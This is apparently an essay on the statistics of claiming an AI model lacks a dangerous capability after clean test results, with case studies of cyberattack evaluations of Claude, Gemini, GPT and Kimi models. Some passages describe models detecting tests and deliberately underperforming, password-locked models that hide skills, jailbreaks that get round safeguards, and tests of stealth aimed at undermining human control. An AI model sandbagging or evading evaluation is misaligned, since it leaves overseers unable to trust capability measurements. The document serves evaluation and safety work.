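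Repeated attempts still help determine whether the model can break into a network at all. With 100 attempts per network, the bound on the share of networks where its success rate is at least 5% drops from 23.7% to 9.6%.

### Tasks built from the same template

Tasks can be correlated with each other too. Suppose the developer designs ten networks and makes three versions of each, with different machine names and passwords. This gives 30 tasks, but a model that fails on one version of a network will probably fail on the other two. The beta-binomial calculation should therefore treat each network design as a task and each version as an attempt at it.

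Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this kind of correlation in two benchmarks. In GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template, the correlation between variants was about 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04. If the developer's model fails once at each of its 30 networks, a correlation of 0.74 gives an upper bound of 19.6% and a correlation of 0.04 gives 9.9%, compared with 9.5% for 30 independent networks. Sharing a source may therefore roughly double the bound or barely change it.

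Qiu mainly asked whether an evaluator can predict the loss of precision before running a test. Scores on 100 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Qiu estimated the correlation from a pilot on 15 of the original questions and used it to predict the ratio of the two standard deviations on the other questions. The prediction was 3.49, and the measured ratio was 3.52. The simple design-effect formula gave only 2.77 because it does not account for the limited pool of templates Qiu drew from.

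On SWE-bench, results from ten earlier AI systems predicted the ratio for a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. Results from three earlier systems predicted it nearly as well. This supports using a correlation estimated from earlier models, at least for planning. But the correlation varied widely between systems, from under 0.01 to about 0.07 for most of them. All of the systems also solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks, so the results don't cover a model that solves none.

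The correction also worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, which resembles how some developers score dangerous capability tests. With ten templates, Qiu's widened nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time. Pilot estimates of the correlation ranged from 0 to 0.61, depending on which questions the pilot included.

If a suite has both templates and repeated attempts, a hierarchical model can represent each level separately. A simpler option is to treat each template as one trial and count it as a success if any attempt at any version of it succeeds. For the developer's ten designs, this gives a bound of 25.9%.

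### One clean result with two bounds

In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) simulated a system with 24 components under three levels of demand and tested a method for detecting faults in it. To measure false alarms, they ran the method once with no faults planted. Twenty components produced enough data to judge, some at more than one level of demand, which made 54 combinations of component and demand level. The bound on the false-alarm rate depends on whether each component or each combination counts as one trial.

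The method raised no false alarms, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% if we count the 20 components as trials and 5.4% if we count the 54 combinations. Zhu and Chang had chosen the component as their unit and 20% as their limit in advance, so the result passed. With a limit of 10%, it would have passed only if they had counted combinations. The component is the safer choice because a component that behaves well at one level of demand may behave well at the others for the same reason. The experiment contained 3,456,000 simulated episodes, but Zhu and Chang state that an episode is not an independent unit.

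### Attempts that add little or nothing

If a developer runs a model so that it nearly always picks its most probable next word, ten attempts at a network may be ten copies of one attempt, and the 30 networks then give at most 30 independent trials. The developer can't tell this from the scores, because ten identical failures are scored the same as ten different ones. The developer has to read the logs to see whether the model tried different approaches. Even different approaches may all fail because the model lacks a skill they all require, so variety in the logs doesn't prove that the attempts are independent.

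A fault in the test environment can affect every task at once. If a firewall setting on the developer's machines blocks the model's tools, all 300 attempts will fail however capable the model is. Suppose the chance of an undetected fault is 2%. A model with a true success rate of 5% then has a 6.8% chance of passing a 59-trial test, and the developer needs 68 independent trials to bring the chance of false clearance back under 5%. If the chance of an undetected fault is above 5%, no number of trials is enough.

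How the developer scores errors matters for the same reason. Mustahsan and colleagues counted attempts that crashed or timed out after two minutes as wrong answers, because users would experience them as failures. In a rule-out claim, this scoring understates the risk, because it counts a broken test as evidence that the model lacks the capability. The developer should fix the fault and repeat those attempts.

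Suppose a security specialist directs the model against one target with a hundred probes, choosing each after seeing how the last one failed. Kaur counts this whole campaign as one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor alike. A second trial requires a new start with a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first campaign. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these calculations in their own favour by counting the probes separately. A hundred failed probes, counted as independent trials, would give an upper bound of 3.0%, whereas one failed campaign gives 95%.

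Kazdan and colleagues also exclude such attempts from their method, along with those in which a model reflects on its earlier answers or repairs its code after seeing an error. The exclusion also applies to the developer's test if the model keeps notes between attempts, in which case its ten tries at a network count as one trial.

Expert campaigns can still be a good use of time, because the threshold has to be set per campaign, and a campaign is far more likely to succeed than a single probe. Ruling out a campaign success rate of 5% would take 59 failed campaigns, but a dangerous model might let a skilled operator succeed in 90% of campaigns. Two independent failures would rule out a rate that high, because both would occur only 1% of the time.

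### Claude 2's four flagged prompts

In July 2023 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.8%. But Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The 4 is a number of prompts, and Anthropic did not report how many individual responses were judged more harmful than a refusal.

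If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. Dividing the four prompts by 1,640 responses would mix the two units and give an upper bound of 0.56%, even though the observed rate could have been as high as 1.2%. The responses were also correlated, since one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses.

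A user receives one response at a time, so the rate per response is more relevant to deployment. It can't be calculated from the published figures, but the 2.8% bound still applies to it under the same assumption about flagging, because a single response is no more likely to be harmful than a set of five is to contain a harmful one. That bound treats the 328 prompts as independent. Gizmodo reported that the prompts included some common "jailbreaks", designed to get around a model's safeguards. If several prompts used the same jailbreak, there were fewer than 328 independent trials.

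## From a low test rate to a missing capability

Suppose the developer has built 59 different practice networks, and its model has tried once to break into each and failed every time. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is 4.95%, just below the 5% threshold. The staff now want to write that the model can't break into corporate networks. To conclude this from the bound, they need five premises, none of which follows from the 59 failures.

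1. The practice networks are a fair sample of the networks that matter.
2. The model had tools, instructions and a budget as good as a real intruder's.
3. The test recorded every success.
4. The model was trying, and it is the system that people will later use.
5. A success rate below 5% is too low to be dangerous.

If one of them is false, the bound can be right about the test and wrong about the danger.

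### Premise 1: the tasks are a fair sample

The developer has no register of corporate networks to sample from, as a pollster has a register of voters, so its engineers write tasks that they know how to build and can score automatically. Strictly, the 4.95% bound applies to the hypothetical networks that the same engineers would have produced if they had continued in the same way, not to the networks that real attackers would target.

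The success rate on real targets could be far higher. Suppose the model can break into any network that runs a certain old mail server, and into no others. If 1% of the engineers' networks would have that server, the model's success rate in the test is 1%, and there is a 55% chance that it fails all 59 trials. If 60% of real targets have the server, an intruder using the model gets into 60% of them. Kaur argues more generally that a clean result on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the rate in another, because the inputs that lead to harm may be rare in the first and common in the second. To set a limit for real targets, the evaluator has to add an assumption that links the two distributions.

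One such assumption is that no type of network is more than three times as common among real targets as in the engineers' output. The real success rate is then at most three times the test rate. To claim that the real rate is below 5%, the developer must show that the test rate is below 1.67%, which takes 179 networks instead of 59. The old mail server would violate this assumption, because it is sixty times as common among real targets as in the engineers' output.

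Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the sets were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. But the queries were ordinary ones rather than attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic. The difference between test prompts and real attacks, which matters most for a safety claim, is therefore still unmeasured.

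Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* what kind of link is enough. Their first result is about average performance in several environments, such as ten kinds of corporate network. If the kinds have nothing in common, the evaluator may need about ten times as many tests as for one kind. If they overlap, the evaluator can test on a single mixture and reweight the results. For example, a network twice as common among banks as in the mixture counts double in the estimate for banks. The number of tests then depends mainly on how large the weights get, and only logarithmically on the number of kinds.

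Their second result concerns claims without exceptions, such as "the model can't break into any of these networks". A model that always fails is hard to tell apart from one that succeeds only on a hidden block of 10,000 tasks out of a billion. A thousand tests have at most a 1% chance of including a task from the block, and if they don't, the two models give the same results. Knowing that the model is simple doesn't help, because even a very small program can recognise such a block. Wu and colleagues prove this for logic circuits and expect something similar for neural networks. The result doesn't apply to the developer's weaker claim, because succeeding on 10,000 tasks in a billion is a success rate of 0.001%, far below 5%.

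A finite number of tests can support a universal claim if the possible models have the right structure. Wu and colleagues give the example of a family of functions in which every wrong function errs on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests expose it. The developer's best defence of premise 1 is a similar argument. If every route into a corporate network requires moving from one machine to the next, and the logs show that the model could not do that on 59 varied networks, it probably can't do it on the next one either. This argument depends on how networks work, so a network expert should check it.

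### Premise 2: elicitation matches what a real user could bring

The success rate depends on both the model and its elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget used to bring out what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't state the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

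Better tools can turn a low success rate into a high one. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could reach key machines or data in 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. In the best earlier setup, the model typed commands itself, guided by a prompt written with an expert's help, and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. The same model succeeded on 37 when it chose high-level steps, such as scanning a network or infecting a machine, and specialised programs carried them out. If each network is one trial, 3 successes in 40 give a 95% upper bound of 18.3%, far below the 92.5% observed with the better tools.

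Barnett and Thiergart describe an earlier case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in the original test, 71% with new tools, and all of them with new tools and several attempts.

A model's success rate also depends on its budget of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, which evaluators usually cap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised its cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, and its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only with the larger budget. An attempt at the higher cap cost about $10 on average, which most attackers could afford. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

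Whether any model could complete one long task depended on the token cap. The task, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A developer with a cap of 10 million could have repeated the task a thousand times without a success and reported a very low upper bound on the success rate.

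More computing doesn't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Each model had ten runs at each task and could submit answers repeatedly. It learned whether an answer was right in only five of those runs. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
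|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On the medical benchmark, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. But McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's results from 71 hacking tasks, on which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

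*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) seems to contradict this for hacking. One model's success rate on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, barely changed when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. But AISI found that each doubling adds roughly the same number of points, so the effect of a single doubling is easy to miss.

The staff have to build the tools and test the model with them, because a safety margin may not cover the tools' effect. Singer and colleagues' tools multiplied the number of successes by about twelve, so a developer could demand a bound of 5%/12, or 0.42%, which takes 718 networks. But this margin assumes that better tools multiply whatever success rate the model already has. A model that can do nothing without the tools and nearly everything with them would have no successes on either 59 or 718 networks, so it would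 pass the test in both cases.

Barnett and Thiergart take this objection furthest, arguing that evaluations cannot establish any upper bound on capability because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has brought out everything a model can do. Against a human attacker, however, the evaluator only needs to bring out more than the attacker can. The evaluator may have advantages here, such as access to a version of the model without safety training or the ability to train it further on dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that current evaluations achieve it, and the advantage disappears if the attacker steals the model. The argument also doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use its abilities better than its evaluators can.

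How good the elicitation must be therefore depends on the attacker. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes varying elicitation to represent attackers with different skills and resources. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve new tasks. The developer can't make that check with its 59 failures, because a score that is zero at every budget can't show where improvement stops. It needs some easier networks on which the model sometimes succeeds, and should raise the budget until the score on those stops rising. The harder networks may need a larger budget still. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, asks evaluators to at least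 report what they spent. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* contrasts a task still unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2.

### Premise 3: the test records successes

If the developer's scoring program accepts only an exact match with the hidden file, a model that breaks in, reads the file and adds a full stop when copying it out may score zero.

If the scorer detects only a share s of real successes, a trial produces a recorded success with probability s × p. The 59 failures put a bound on that product, so the developer has to divide the bound by s to get one for p. If s is 0.8, the bound rises from 4.95% to 6.2%, and the model no longer passes. To plan for an imperfect scorer, the developer replaces p0 with s × p0 in the formula for the number of trials:

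n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s × p0)

| Share of successes detected (s) | Clean trials needed for a 5% claim |
|---|---|
| 100% | 59 |
| 95% | 62 |
| 90% | 66 |
| 80% | 74 |
| 50% | 119 |

Only fifteen extra networks are needed to make up for a scorer that misses one success in five. But the correction assumes that the scorer is equally likely to miss any success. If it misses every break-in of one kind, such as ones where the model reads a backup copy of the file, s is zero for that kind and no number of trials is enough.

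Scorers sometimes record a success as a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which AI agents operate websites and desktop software. Two AI judges read every record, and two groups of people reviewed the cases on which the judges disagreed and a sample of the rest. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the scorer had rejected the result. In another 7 (4.7%), the task was broken. One asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The scorer had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 results on one benchmark, while the reviewers found no errors in 24 on another.

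The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, so a developer can't subtract it from 1 to get s. Suppose an agent has 50 recorded successes and 50 recorded failures, and 10.7% of the recorded failures are really successes. The scorer accepted 50 of about 55 real successes, so s is about 90%. If the agent instead has 10 recorded successes and 90 recorded failures, with the same 10.7% error, the scorer accepted 10 of about 20, and s is about 51%. To estimate s, the evaluator has to start from known successes and count how many the scorer accepts.

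Broken tasks need a different correction. Failing on a network that nobody could break into gives no information about the model's ability, so the developer should remove that network from the count. If 3 of the 59 networks turn out to be broken, 56 trials remain, and the upper bound is 5.2%.

Tasks can also break after the evaluator has checked them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that changes to websites had disabled some checks in a benchmark of desktop tasks, so the benchmark's web browsing section understated performance by 28%. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a grader that never ran but whose output looked like an ordinary result.

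Scorers also make the opposite mistake of counting failures as successes. *Incident-Arena* (2026) cites a finding that 7.8% of the program fixes that one benchmark counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. In a rule-out test this error is less harmful, because somebody will look closely at a recorded break-in, while recorded failures attract much less attention. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises evaluators to treat a score of 0% over many trials as a sign of a broken task or grader before concluding that the model is incapable, but a developer hoping for 0% has little incentive to follow that advice.

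### Positive controls

The remedy is to run the same test on a positive control, a system known to have the capability, and see whether the test detects it.

The simplest version replays a known solution on each network. This shows that a break-in is possible and that the scorer records it. Suppose the staff replay 30 solutions and the scorer accepts all of them. By the same reasoning as for zero successes, the 95% lower bound on s is 0.05^(1/30), or 90.5%. If the developer combines this figure with a 95% bound on the model's recorded successes, the total chance of error could be nearly 10%, because either bound could be wrong. To keep the total at 5%, the developer can allow 2.5% for each. The lower bound on s is then 88.4%, and the claim needs 82 clean trials.

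Replaying a solution checks only the network and the scorer. A stronger control is to have a capable person or AI system attempt the task from the model's starting point, with the same instructions, tools and time limit. If an expert fails on half the networks under those conditions, we learn little from the model's failures on those networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that human experts have worked through more than a third of the institute's shorter hacking tasks. AISI timed the experts to measure difficulty, but an expert's success also shows that the task can be solved.

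Kaur argues that a clean result can't be weighed without a positive control. The weight also depends on how the test performs against safe models. Suppose a campaign to get harmful output from a model would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then favours the hypothesis that the model is safe by a factor of nine. If the success rate against safe models were 85%, the factor would be only 1.5. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models with known capabilities but almost never report how often their tests detect those capabilities.

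Controls have two limits. The staff can replay only the solutions they know, so the scorer may still reject a valid solution that only the model finds. And no control is available for a capability that no person or system yet has.

### Premise 4: the model tries, and it is the model people will use

A model may fail a test because it refuses the task. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5 because a safeguard in the public interface blocks attacks. If they had scored the blocked runs as failures, they would have measured the safeguard rather than the models' capability. To measure what a model can do, an evaluator needs a version without such safeguards, since an intruder may find a way around them.

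A model may also recognise that it is in a test and fail on purpose. *Incident-Arena* cites research showing that models can often tell tests from ordinary use. More trials don't help, because a model that holds back whenever it notices a test can fail all 59 trials for that same reason. An ordinary positive control doesn't help either, because the control system isn't holding back.

Researchers therefore also use models that hide an ability as controls. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses models that show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, and tests whether altering a model's internal activity brings the skill back without the password. Altering the activity worked as well as further training. But what worked on models trained to hide a skill did not carry over to models instructed to hide it, so success on these controls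 is weak evidence about a model that hides an ability without being deliberately trained or instructed to. Barnett and Thiergart point out that further training is also limited, because evaluators need examples to train on and have none for an attack that no human has thought of.

In spring 2026 AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated attacks, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower", the second of which involves industrial control systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the early version completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete "Cooling Tower". A newer version then completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, since two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour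 about one time in five. "Cooling Tower" is the clearer case, because if the early version had failed ten independent attempts, the upper bound on its success rate would have been 25.9%, below the newer version's observed 30%.

Both versions had the same name. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research group Epoch AI found that this misled people who compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's rival model, GPT-5.5. It reported that some published tests used the early version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the organisations with access to the model received the much stronger later one. A developer can avoid this by tying its claim to one version of the model with one set of tools, and repeating the test when either changes.

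### Premise 5: the threshold marks danger

The 5% threshold is the developer's judgement about risk, and under the companies' own safety frameworks, the company that wants to release the model usually makes that judgement.

The developer could base the threshold on an attacker's costs, because intruders can try repeatedly. In one of Irregular's hacking challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. Irregular says such a challenge should count as practically solved. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, a 5% success rate means $200 per break-in. If the developer believes a price above $1,000 would deter the intruders it worries about, the threshold should be 1%, and the test needs 299 networks. If the price of an attempt later halves, the threshold must halve too.

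A higher threshold may be reasonable for other attackers. Irregular gives the example of a state-backed group with one well-guarded target. A failed attempt alerts the defenders and may permanently close that route. The group needs a high chance of success within a few tries, so a model that succeeds one time in twenty is of little use to it. The same model could therefore fall below the threshold for this threat but exceed it for the other.

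A single rate also doesn't show which targets a model succeeds against. A model that breaks into 4% of all networks is below the threshold, but few people would call it safe if those were the hospital networks.

The confidence level also needs a justification. Kaur bases the required strength of evidence on how much more harm would come from releasing a dangerous model than from a needless delay. If the harm is a hundred times greater, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the test result must be 100 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% to that standard takes 915 prompts without a harmful output, about three times the 299 needed for a 1% threshold at the usual 5% level. Kaur also wants developers to publish their target rates and decision rules before testing, and independent bodies to judge whether the design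 supports the claim. Independent review matters because a threshold published in advance can still be lax.

### Tasks easier than the real thing

The objections so far all weaken the claim. A developer can reply that its test is stricter than necessary because the practice networks are easier to attack than real ones. AISI's simulated networks, for instance, have no active defenders, and the model starts with access and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. A model that can't take over such a network is unlikely to take over a defended one.

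If that is right, the developer can replace the premise of a fair sample with a weaker one, that a real target is at least as hard as the practice networks. The true rate may then be well below the bound. The developer can also accept a somewhat higher threshold, since 5% on easy networks might correspond to 1% on real ones. An easy suite gives much less support to the other premises, because a broken scorer or a model that holds back will produce zeros on easy tasks too.

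However, "easier" has to mean easier for the model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. In "Cooling Tower", the early Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part and never reached the industrial controls. AISI therefore warned that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An intruder who got past the office computers by other means could have used the model against the industrial controls, where it had not been tested.

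The same question arises for precursor tasks, which test a simpler skill that the dangerous capability is supposed to require. Failure on these tasks rules out the dangerous capability only if it really does require the simpler skill. Barnett and Thiergart add that precursor tasks are a poor guide to future models, because a new model may acquire the simpler skill and the dangerous capability together, without warning.

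If the test tasks are harder than a real attack, a model could fail all of them and still be dangerous. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) rank tests by the level of danger each can reveal, and assume that a model always fails tests above its true level. If a model's true level is above the threshold, the chance that no test reveals this is e^(−R), where R is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's level. Getting that chance down to 5% takes an R of about 3, the same constant as in the rule of three. Tests above the model's level add nothing to R, so a suite of very hard tasks can miss a model that has only just crossed the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests of severe dangers and tests near the best current estimate of what models can do.

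Some test suites are also becoming too easy for current models. On the six longest tasks in AISI's narrower hacking suite, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more, Mythos Preview succeeded every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. A developer can't use those tasks to argue that such a model is incapable. It has to build harder ones, and an argument based on them would again depend on premise 1.

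## What published test suites support

In November 2025, Google DeepMind tested its new model Gemini 3 Pro for hacking ability. The model solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the company's existing suite, so that suite could no longer support a claim that the model was incapable. The company had also commissioned 13 newer, harder challenges, and the model solved none. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the second result preliminary but treats it as confirmation that the model is below the company's critical capability level for cyberattacks.

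If each new challenge is one independent trial, 0 successes in 13 give a 95% upper bound of 20.6% on the success rate. A model that could solve one in ten such challenges would fail all 13 about a quarter of the time.

### Gemini 3 Pro's 13 new challenges

Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. It reports 75 attempts per challenge for Gemini 3 Pro but gives no separate figure for the new set. If the 75 applies there too, the model failed 975 times, and the bound depends on whether a trial means an attempt or a challenge.

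| Trial | Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt at one particular challenge | 75 | 3.9% | One more attempt at that challenge |
| Attempt at any of the challenges | 975 | 0.3% | One attempt at a new challenge, but only if all challenges are equally hard |
| Challenge | 13 | 20.6% | Solving a new challenge of this kind within 75 attempts |
| Type of attack | 7 | 34.8% | The same, if challenges based on one type of attack succeed or fail together |

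The table includes the last row because the new set covers seven types of attack, so some of the 13 challenges must share a type. The degree of similarity between those challenges is unknown, so the right figure for a new challenge could be anywhere from about 21% to 35%.

The older challenges are a partial positive control. The model's 11 successes on them show that it was trying, that its tools worked and that the scorer could record a success, but not that each of the 13 new environments worked. For that, Google DeepMind relied on spot-checking the logs for 12 kinds of fault, such as error messages from the test environment.

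Google DeepMind's critical level covers a model that helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional severe harm. Its security experts looked at the results and judged the model to be below that level. The company did not translate the level into a success rate, and it used none of these percentages in its decision.

That judgement relies heavily on the new set. Each of its 13 challenges simulates a complete multi-stage attack, such as scouting a network, exploiting a flaw, mapping the machines behind it and then exploiting another. The older challenges test single steps that usually slow attackers down, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. A model could fail to finish any complete attack and still save a human attacker weeks of work on the single steps, which is the kind of saving Google DeepMind's own threat model is about. The single-step results count against the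 judgement, since 11 successes in 12 trials give a 95% lower bound of 66% on the success rate.

The 11 successes put the model above an "alert threshold", which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. In response, Google DeepMind kept its cyber safeguards in place. It also counted two challenges as solved even though the model had used unintended shortcuts, because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

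Other suites in the same report are smaller still. Google DeepMind used 11 challenges on situational awareness (whether a model can work out and use the details of its own setup) and 4 on stealth to test whether the model could undermine human control. An earlier, similar version of Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 and 1 of the 4, which gives upper bounds of 56% and 75% on its success rates. These counts are compatible with success rates above one half, so they don't show that the model rarely succeeds at such tasks. The company still concluded that the model had not reached the relevant level. It argued that causing severe harm in this way would take basic situational awareness together with stealth at the level of the best humans, and that the model has not shown this combination.

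To test AI research ability, the company used five tasks from a public benchmark, each of which would take a human engineer several hours. It computed error bars by resampling 24 runs per task, so they reflect how much the score would vary if the model repeated those five tasks, but not how well it would do on different ones.

### A revised count for Gemini 2.0 Flash

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an earlier Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 hacking challenges, 12 of them hard. According to the text of the first version, from March 2025, the model solved none of the hard challenges, which gives an upper bound of 22.1%. A later version reports that it solved one, which raises the bound to 33.9%.

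A table in the first version already lists a hard challenge that the model solved in 10% of its runs, so the success did not come from further testing. The model had to find a hidden string in a large file system without setting off a security program called Wazuh, and without being told how the program detects intruders.

| Difficulty | Text of the first version | Table in the first version | Later version |
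|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (8 challenges) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Medium (28) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hard (12) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The later counts match the table in the first version. The first version also gives the model's success rate on easy challenges as 50%, which fits four out of eight, not six out of eight. So Rodriguez and colleagues probably corrected a counting error rather than retesting the model.

Miscounting one challenge in the suite of 12 moved the bound by 12 percentage points, whereas choosing between the Clopper-Pearson and Wilson methods with 50 trials moves it by less than one point. In a suite this small, an evaluator gains more from checking each challenge's outcome twice than from refining the statistics.

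The evaluators could also have missed the success. The first version reports 1,270 runs, or about 25 per challenge. If the model's true success rate on the hard challenge is 10%, it would fail all 25 runs about 7% of the time, and would fail ten runs in a row 35% of the time. The overall result of 209 successes in 1,270 runs does not bound the rate on hard challenges, because it includes two challenges that only test basic instruction-following.

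The conclusion also changed between versions. In the first, Rodriguez and colleagues judged the model incapable of significantly assisting with high-impact attacks. In the later version, they made the narrower claim that it lacked the skills to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities". Neither claim follows from a count of hard challenges, though the narrower one is easier to defend for a model that got past a security program.

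These challenges appear to be the same set that Gemini 3 Pro nearly completed in November. Gemini 2.5 models, tested between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, solved 6 of the 12 hard ones. Google DeepMind warns against a strict comparison because Gemini 3 Pro had extra tools, including web search, and more steps per attempt. Even so, within eight months the lower bound for the company's newest model (66%) was about twice the upper bound for Gemini 2.0 Flash (34%). The earlier bound may have been correct, but it applied only to a model that Google had already replaced.

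### Ten attempts at a simulated corporate network

The UK's AI Security Institute uses a small number of very long tasks. "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps, and a model succeeds only if it completes them all. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None succeeded, and the best run stopped at step 22.

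In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. The table combines the results AISI published that month, its May update, and a test that the US standards agency NIST ran that summer on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. A trial is one attempt at this network with a budget of up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Result published | Full completions | 95% upper bound |
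|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | April 2026 | 0 of 5 | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 25.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 60.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 85.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Summer 2026 | 1 of 10 | 39.4% |

AISI presented the zeros as a measure of progress and did not claim that they ruled anything out, which was wise given the confidence bounds. If Opus 4.6 had a one in five chance of taking over the whole network on each attempt, it would still fail ten times in a row 11% of the time.

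AISI also made 15 runs of Opus 4.5 with up to 10 million tokens each, again without a completion. That gives an upper bound of 18.1%, lower than the 45.1% from the five longer runs, but for an attacker with a tenth of the token budget.

The completions alone are weak evidence that the early Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. If the two were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, Mythos Preview would get all three successes about one time in ten. The number of steps is more informative, with Mythos Preview averaging 22 and Opus 4.6 averaging 16. Steps also showed progress earlier. The average with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, while completions stayed at zero for eighteen months before the first success.

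Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, almost the same as Opus 4.6, and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. One success in ten is statistically hardly different from none, because a model with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts. But an evaluator may draw very different conclusions from the two results. NIST concluded from the one success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own.

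A published count can also change without a new model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs. AISI later reported 3 of 10. The additional success raises the upper bound from 50.7% to 60.7%. A claim based on ten runs should therefore include the date of the result as well as the model's name.

AISI's second simulation, a seven-step attack on industrial controls called "Cooling Tower", went unsolved slightly longer than the first. The seven models in AISI's earlier study never got past step 3. No model had completed the attack when AISI tested GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The newer Mythos Preview completed it the following month.

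AISI would have learned little about other networks even from a much longer run of failures on one. After 59 failed attempts at "The Last Ones", it could have said with 95% confidence that a model's success rate on that network was below 5%. But AISI had only two networks, and if each counts as one trial, failing on both gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the success rate across networks.

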